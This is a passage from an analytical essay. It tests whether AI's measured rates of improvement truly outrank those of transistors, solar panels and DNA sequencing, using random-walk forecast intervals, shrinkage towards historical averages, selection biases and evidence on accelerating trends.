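That survey is a better comparison for algorithmic efficiency than the hardware lists or the patent predictions, and by its standard the rate is high but not extraordinary. No dataset records how quickly the cost of a fixed result fell for earlier kinds of software, or how quickly earlier software took on longer jobs. The price of a fixed capability and the length of tasks therefore rank first in comparison with motors, solar panels and memory chips, not with other software.

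## Whether the ranking survives short records and selective data

The rankings treat every k as equally well known, but Farmer and Lafond's record for transistors covers 38 years, while the record of AI's price for a fixed capability covers 20 months. Any technology can have a lucky year or two, and a short record contains few ordinary years to balance them. People also didn't choose at random which technologies to record or which AI measures to publish.

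### How luck affects a measured rate

Farmer and Lafond model progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of what a dollar buys, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + k + n(t)

Here n(t) is the year's random shock, whose effect is permanent. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation V, the technology's volatility.

The estimate of k from m yearly changes is the true k plus the average of m shocks. Independent shocks partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of V√m rather than Vm. Dividing by m gives

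standard error of k = V/√m

A record has to be four times as long to halve the standard error. Solar panels have a V of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, so the standard error is 0.026, about a quarter of their k of 0.10. With three yearly changes, it would be 0.087, nearly as large as k.

More frequent readings improve the estimate of V but not of k, because the estimate of k depends only on the first and last points. Twelve quarters of chip prices would estimate k no more precisely than three annual figures.

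An ordinary straight-line fit treats deviations from the line as temporary, and its standard error shrinks with the 1.5 power of the record's length, much faster than the random walk's. If shocks are really permanent, the straight-line fit therefore tends to give too narrow an interval for a short record. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series are too short to test directly whether shocks are permanent or temporary, but the random walk made better forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

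A forecast has two sources of error. Over a horizon of τ years, new shocks contribute a variance of V²τ. The error in k contributes V²τ²/m, because a mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year. Together they give

forecast variance = V²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. For a forecast five years ahead, their sum is 5.8 with 33 years of data and 13.3 with three years.

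These formulas assume that V is known. Estimating V from the same m changes raises the expected squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.07 for solar panels and 2 for a record with five changes. Epoch AI's chip record has three changes, so the denominator is zero and the factor is undefined.

### The correction for autocorrelation

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data. They used six consecutive years of costs to forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected under the model.

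The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years. Many of the data points are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk produces this pattern by itself. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = k + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1)

With θ at 0.63, a shock has 63% of its original effect again a year later. The forecast variance becomes V²A*/(1 + θ²), where

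A* = −2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m)

and the standard error of k becomes

(V/√m)·√(1 + 0.90(m − 1)/m)

where 0.90 is 2θ/(1 + θ²). For records of ten years or more, this widens the interval by 34 to 38%.

The value of 0.63 matches the size of past forecast errors. Estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model, such as ignoring changes in the underlying rate. Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is well specified. That matters less for setting a realistic forecast interval than for explaining the errors, because the higher value still reproduces their size.

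Forecasting from production instead of time is unlikely to make up for a short record. Lafond and colleagues found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### An interval for AI's algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency has the longest record of the AI rates that qualify for the ranking, 11 years, with a k of 1.04. It has no yearly series from which to calculate V, so the volatility has to come from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster technologies are more volatile:

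V = 0.02 + 0.76k

This line explains 87% of the variation. For a k of 1.04, it gives a V of 0.81. Dividing V by √11 gives a standard error of 0.24, and correcting for autocorrelation raises that to 0.33. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of k, from 0.39 to 1.69.

The same steps give intervals for the other rates.

| AI measure | k | Years | Volatility V | Standard error | 95% interval |
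|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, performance per dollar | 0.40 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.06 to 0.86 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.04 | 11 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 1.69 |
| Task length since 2019 | 1.29 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 2.28 |
| Price of a fixed capability | 1.53 | 1.7 | 1.18 | 1.07 | −0.56 to 3.62 |

These intervals are much wider than the published ones because they cover a different kind of uncertainty. METR's interval for task length, 1.14 to 1.56, allows for chance in which tasks were used, but not in which seven years were observed. It is the relevant interval for how fast AI improved in those years. The wider interval is relevant when k is treated as a lasting property of the technology, as it more or less is in a ranking against transistors and electric motors.

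The volatilities are the weakest part of the calculation. The fastest technology used to fit the line is DNA sequencing, at 0.84, so the line has to be extrapolated for three of the four AI rates. It also overstates the volatility of transistors (0.40 against an actual 0.24) and hard disks (0.46 against 0.32). Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, which explains less of the variation but rises more slowly. It gives algorithmic efficiency a V of 0.52 and an interval of 0.62 to 1.46.

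The rates for older technologies are uncertain too. Transistors have a k of 0.50 and, with 37 yearly changes, a standard error of only 0.05. Sequencing has 12 changes and a standard error of 0.32, about the same as for AI's algorithms. If the errors are independent, the underlying rate for AI's algorithms has roughly a 95% chance of being higher than the rate for transistors, but only about a two in three chance of being higher than the rate for sequencing.

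### The fastest stretches of older technologies

A short AI record may cover an unusually good period, while an older technology's long record averages good and bad ones. One way to correct for this is to compare the AI record with the older technology's best stretch of the same length.

DNA sequencing has the best data for this. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centers it funds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio print the whole series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

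| Date | Cost per genome | k since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 0.43 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | 3.04 |
| October 2010 | $29,092 | 1.23 |
| October 2012 | $6,618 | 0.74 |
| May 2022 | $562 | 0.26 |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell 21-fold in a single year. It fell about 1,080-fold in the five years from October 2007, which gives a k of 1.40. The best five-year stretch, from April 2007 to April 2012, has a k of 1.47, and the whole record has a k of 0.58. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that NHGRI's figures are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would typically add about 0.02 to each k.

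| AI measure | Length of record | AI's k | Sequencing's best stretch of similar length | Sequencing's k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed capability | 20 months | 1.53 | October 2007 to July 2009 | 2.40 |
| Task length since 2024 | under 2 years | 2.86 | October 2007 to October 2009 | 2.31 |
| Task length since 2023 | 2.7 years | 1.94 | July 2007 to April 2010 | 2.05 |
| Chips, performance per dollar | 3 years | 0.40 | April 2007 to April 2010 | 1.89 |
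| Task length since 2019 | 6.8 years | 1.29 | July 2005 to April 2012 | 1.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 11 years | 1.04 | October 2004 to October 2015 | 0.87 |

DNA sequencing has improved much faster than the price of AI has fallen, and slightly faster than AI's task length has grown since 2023. AI has improved faster than sequencing on task length since 2024 and on the two longest records, but by less than a quarter in each case. So at least one older technology has improved at about AI's pace over a period as long as most of the AI records cover.

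The test puts AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because it compares AI's whole record with a period chosen because sequencing improved fastest in it. But nearly all of AI's data come from the years after it became a boom industry, which may turn out to be AI's fastest period too.

Computing doesn't come as close. Nordhaus's rate for 1985 to 1995 is 0.74, so the rate in at least one five-year half of that decade was 0.74 or higher. Farmer and Lafond's volatilities give a rough idea of how much faster a good five years could be. Five years that were two standard deviations better than average would have a k of 0.78 for transistors, 0.90 for memory chips and 0.96 for hard disks. These are estimates rather than observed prices, but they suggest that computing hardware improved a little more slowly in its best five years than AI's algorithms did on average over eleven years.

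### What happened in DNA sequencing

The sudden fall came from a change in sequencing technology. Until October 2007 the centers used Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008 NHGRI's figures are for second-generation machines, most of which read much shorter stretches but far more cheaply.

The switch makes the cost per genome an awkward measure. Short reads are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumes the most widely used new machines must read each part of the genome 30 times, compared with 6 for Sanger sequencing. A genome in 2012 therefore required five times as much raw sequence as one in 2007. Based on the cost per unit of raw sequence, the five-year k would be about 1.72 instead of 1.40.

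The later sequencing figures, however, are for an easier job, because laboratories can line up the fragments against an existing reference genome instead of assembling them from nothing. The figures also leave out quality control, technology development and most of the data analysis. Similarly, the cost of running an AI model on a test leaves out the research that produced the model.

According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, NHGRI's funding for its sequencing centers dropped by about 30% between 2007 and 2012, so rising budgets at the centers don't explain the fall. The makers of the machines had other customers, so total spending on the technology may well have grown, but the series is still a cleaner case of improvement than AI training compute.

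Sequencing's record after 2012 is a reason for caution about AI's ranking. Measured from October 2007 to October 2012, sequencing would have ranked first among the measured technologies by a wide margin. Over the next nine and a half years, its k was 0.26, below that of ordinary computer processors. Farmer and Lafond's method would have given an interval of 0.15 to 2.64, which seems too wide to be useful but did contain the later rate, near the lower end.

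### Shrinking AI's rate towards the historical average

An extreme measurement from a short record is probably partly due to luck. Statisticians adjust for this with shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards its group's average and moves the noisiest estimates furthest.

Suppose the true rates of all technologies follow a bell curve with an average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the values for the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's ranking. Suppose also that AI's algorithms belong to the same group, and that their measured k of 1.04 has the standard error of 0.33 calculated above. The weight on the measurement is the group's variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

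0.15²/(0.15² + 0.33²) = 0.17

The shrunken rate is 0.11 + 0.17 × (1.04 − 0.11), or 0.27. That is about a quarter of the measured rate.

This result depends on assuming that the rates follow a bell curve, which fits such skewed rates poorly. Sequencing, for example, is almost five standard deviations above the average. The log-normal already fitted to the thirty performance domains allows for a long upper tail. In that distribution, ln k has an average of −1.90 and a standard deviation of 0.98. The standard error of ln k is roughly 0.33/1.04, or 0.32, so the weight on the measured rate rises to 0.91 and the shrunken rate is 0.87.

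A fair ranking has to shrink the other technologies in the same way.

| Technology | Measured k | Shrunk with a bell curve in k | Shrunk with a bell curve in ln k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed AI capability | 1.53 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| AI's algorithmic efficiency | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

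Under the first assumption, transistors and hard disks overtake AI because their rates are much better established. Under the second, both AI rates stay ahead, although the rate for the price of a fixed capability drops behind the one for algorithmic efficiency and barely leads sequencing. The price measure falls furthest in both columns because its 20 months of data get little weight.

The logarithmic version seems more reasonable given the shape of the data, but the crude version did better in the one case where we can check it. Farmer and Lafond's sequencing series ends in October 2013 with a k of 0.84. From then until May 2022 the rate was 0.26, close to the crude version's prediction of 0.24 and far from the logarithmic version's 0.67. One case can't settle the choice, especially one that stands out because it was extreme.

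The result also depends on which technologies AI is grouped with. If AI belongs with the five fastest technologies in the cost data, which have an average k of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.18, the first method gives algorithmic efficiency a rate of 0.66 instead of 0.27. But choosing that group after seeing how fast AI improves assumes part of the answer.

### Which way selection pushes

Longer records would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of choosing what to measure.

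| Selection effect | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Datasets leave out technologies that failed or never improved | The typical rate looks too high, so AI looks less unusual than it is |
| Datasets leave out technologies with short or broken records | Some fast newcomers are missing, so AI may look more unusual |
| Researchers publish AI measures that move | AI looks too fast |
| Researchers drop saturated benchmarks | AI usually looks too fast, though keeping them would make it look too slow |
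| Analysts start the record after a speed-up | AI looks too fast |
| AI's records stop today, before any slowdown | AI looks too fast |

Survivorship bias counts against AI, but it mostly affects the middle of the ranking. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, which excludes any invention that companies abandoned after four. Adding such failures would lower the median rate of improvement, but hardly any of them would rank near AI. The ten-year minimum would also exclude AI's price and task-length records, and nobody knows how many other technologies improved rapidly for a few years without leaving a usable series.

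Whether AI ranks first depends more on the choice of AI measures. The existing measures mostly cover work that a computer can check, and models did worse on the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed such tasks and was not surprised by the results. The title of a paper by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A ranking based on judgment tasks would probably place AI lower, but METR's record of them is still too short to calculate a k.

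Saturation can bias a trend in either direction. A test that models have nearly mastered hides further progress, while its replacement can overstate progress because researchers usually choose one that leaves current models room to improve. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the longest time horizon was 12 hours, warns that the newest points could be far too high or far too low because they were close to the limit of METR's tasks. METR had already reduced the uncertainty by doubling the number of long tasks. It reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but the revision also raised the estimated growth rate.

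The selection of models is a smaller worry. METR says on its time-horizon dashboard that it may skip some releases, and it retested only 14 of 33 models on the new tasks, partly because some of the others were far from the frontier. Omitting weak models has little effect on a trend drawn through the best ones.

The task-length k more than doubles if the record starts in 2024 instead of 2019, and even moving the start within 2023 changes it noticeably. For the period ending with Claude Opus 4.5, k is about 1.7 if the record starts with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and about 2.2 if it starts with the November 2023 version. The two versions had almost the same time horizon, so the later start leaves out eight months without progress.

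The same temptation exists with other technologies. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the break points in their computing series by judgment, though they had reasons. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned in 2009 that one can tell almost any story by choosing which segments of a trend to fit. Using the full record is the safest protection, so the ranking uses the full-record figure of 1.29 for task length.

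Four of the six effects tend to make AI's improvement look faster than it is, but nobody has measured their combined size. The overstatement would have to be about a quarter for algorithmic efficiency to rank level with sequencing, about a half for task length, and about 80% for the price of a fixed capability.

### Whether agreement between AI measures helps

Supporters of a high ranking can reply that algorithmic efficiency, task length and the price of a fixed capability all show a high rate of improvement. If the errors in these three estimates were independent, their weighted average would be 1.14, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.66. This interval is narrower than any of the three individual ones, but its lower end is still below the rate for sequencing.

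The errors in the three measures are probably far from independent. The measures cover many of the same companies and overlapping years, and a burst of investment or a single good idea would raise all three. Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run, so the fall in price partly reflects the same progress.

The numbers also measure different things, so they could differ and still be right. For example, task length could double every year while prices fell tenfold. The numbers' rough agreement shows that AI's high rate isn't a quirk of one test or research group, but it gives little evidence about whether the past few years were typical.

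ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changes the doubling times. Mistakes in timing the tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the trend, though the record is still short.

### Rates that rise over time

A stronger reply is that the model may be wrong to assume a constant k. If progress in information technology normally speeds up, AI's high recent rate could continue a long pattern, and shrinking it towards the average of earlier decades would be a mistake.

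Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six series that Koh and Magee had collected. The series cover storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured with and without cost, and five of them start in the nineteenth century. Like the later MIT work, they use only record-setting points. Nagy and colleagues fitted

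ln Q(t) = (1/λ)·ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

to each series, where α and β set the level and pace. When λ is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential with k equal to β. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.1, for example, a doubling time of ten years would become about three after a century.

λ was negative in all six series, by a statistically significant amount, so the researchers rejected a constant rate every time. A single k fitted to a century of computing therefore understates how fast computing was improving at the end of it. This raises the bar for AI as well as defending it, because the fair comparison is with the later, faster rates of the older technologies.

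The formula can't hold forever, because a doubling time that shrinks steadily reaches zero on some date, when performance would be infinite. Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainty about those dates too large for a meaningful forecast. Two exponentials joined at a break point fitted five of the six series slightly better than the accelerating curve, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The data therefore can't distinguish steady acceleration from a single jump to a higher rate, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

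The cost of computing on ordinary processors has fallen much more slowly since 2005 than in the two decades before, which is a reason for caution. Nagy and colleagues had already doubted whether the trends could last, quoting Jurvetson's observation that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

Unlike storage and transmission technologies, AI systems now help to develop their successors, which might accelerate AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's estimates for Anthropic to mean that AI assistance is already making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This happened sooner than they had expected, and they moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

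If they are right, Farmer and Lafond's model is the wrong tool for AI, because it keeps k constant and treats shocks as random. Shrinking the rate towards 0.11 would then discard a real change in how the technology develops. But sequencing also had a good causal explanation for its fast years, the switch to new machines, and it still slowed down once laboratories had switched. A feedback loop could last longer than a one-time switch, but METR's evidence for the loop covers about a year at one company, which is too little to distinguish the two by the growth rate alone.
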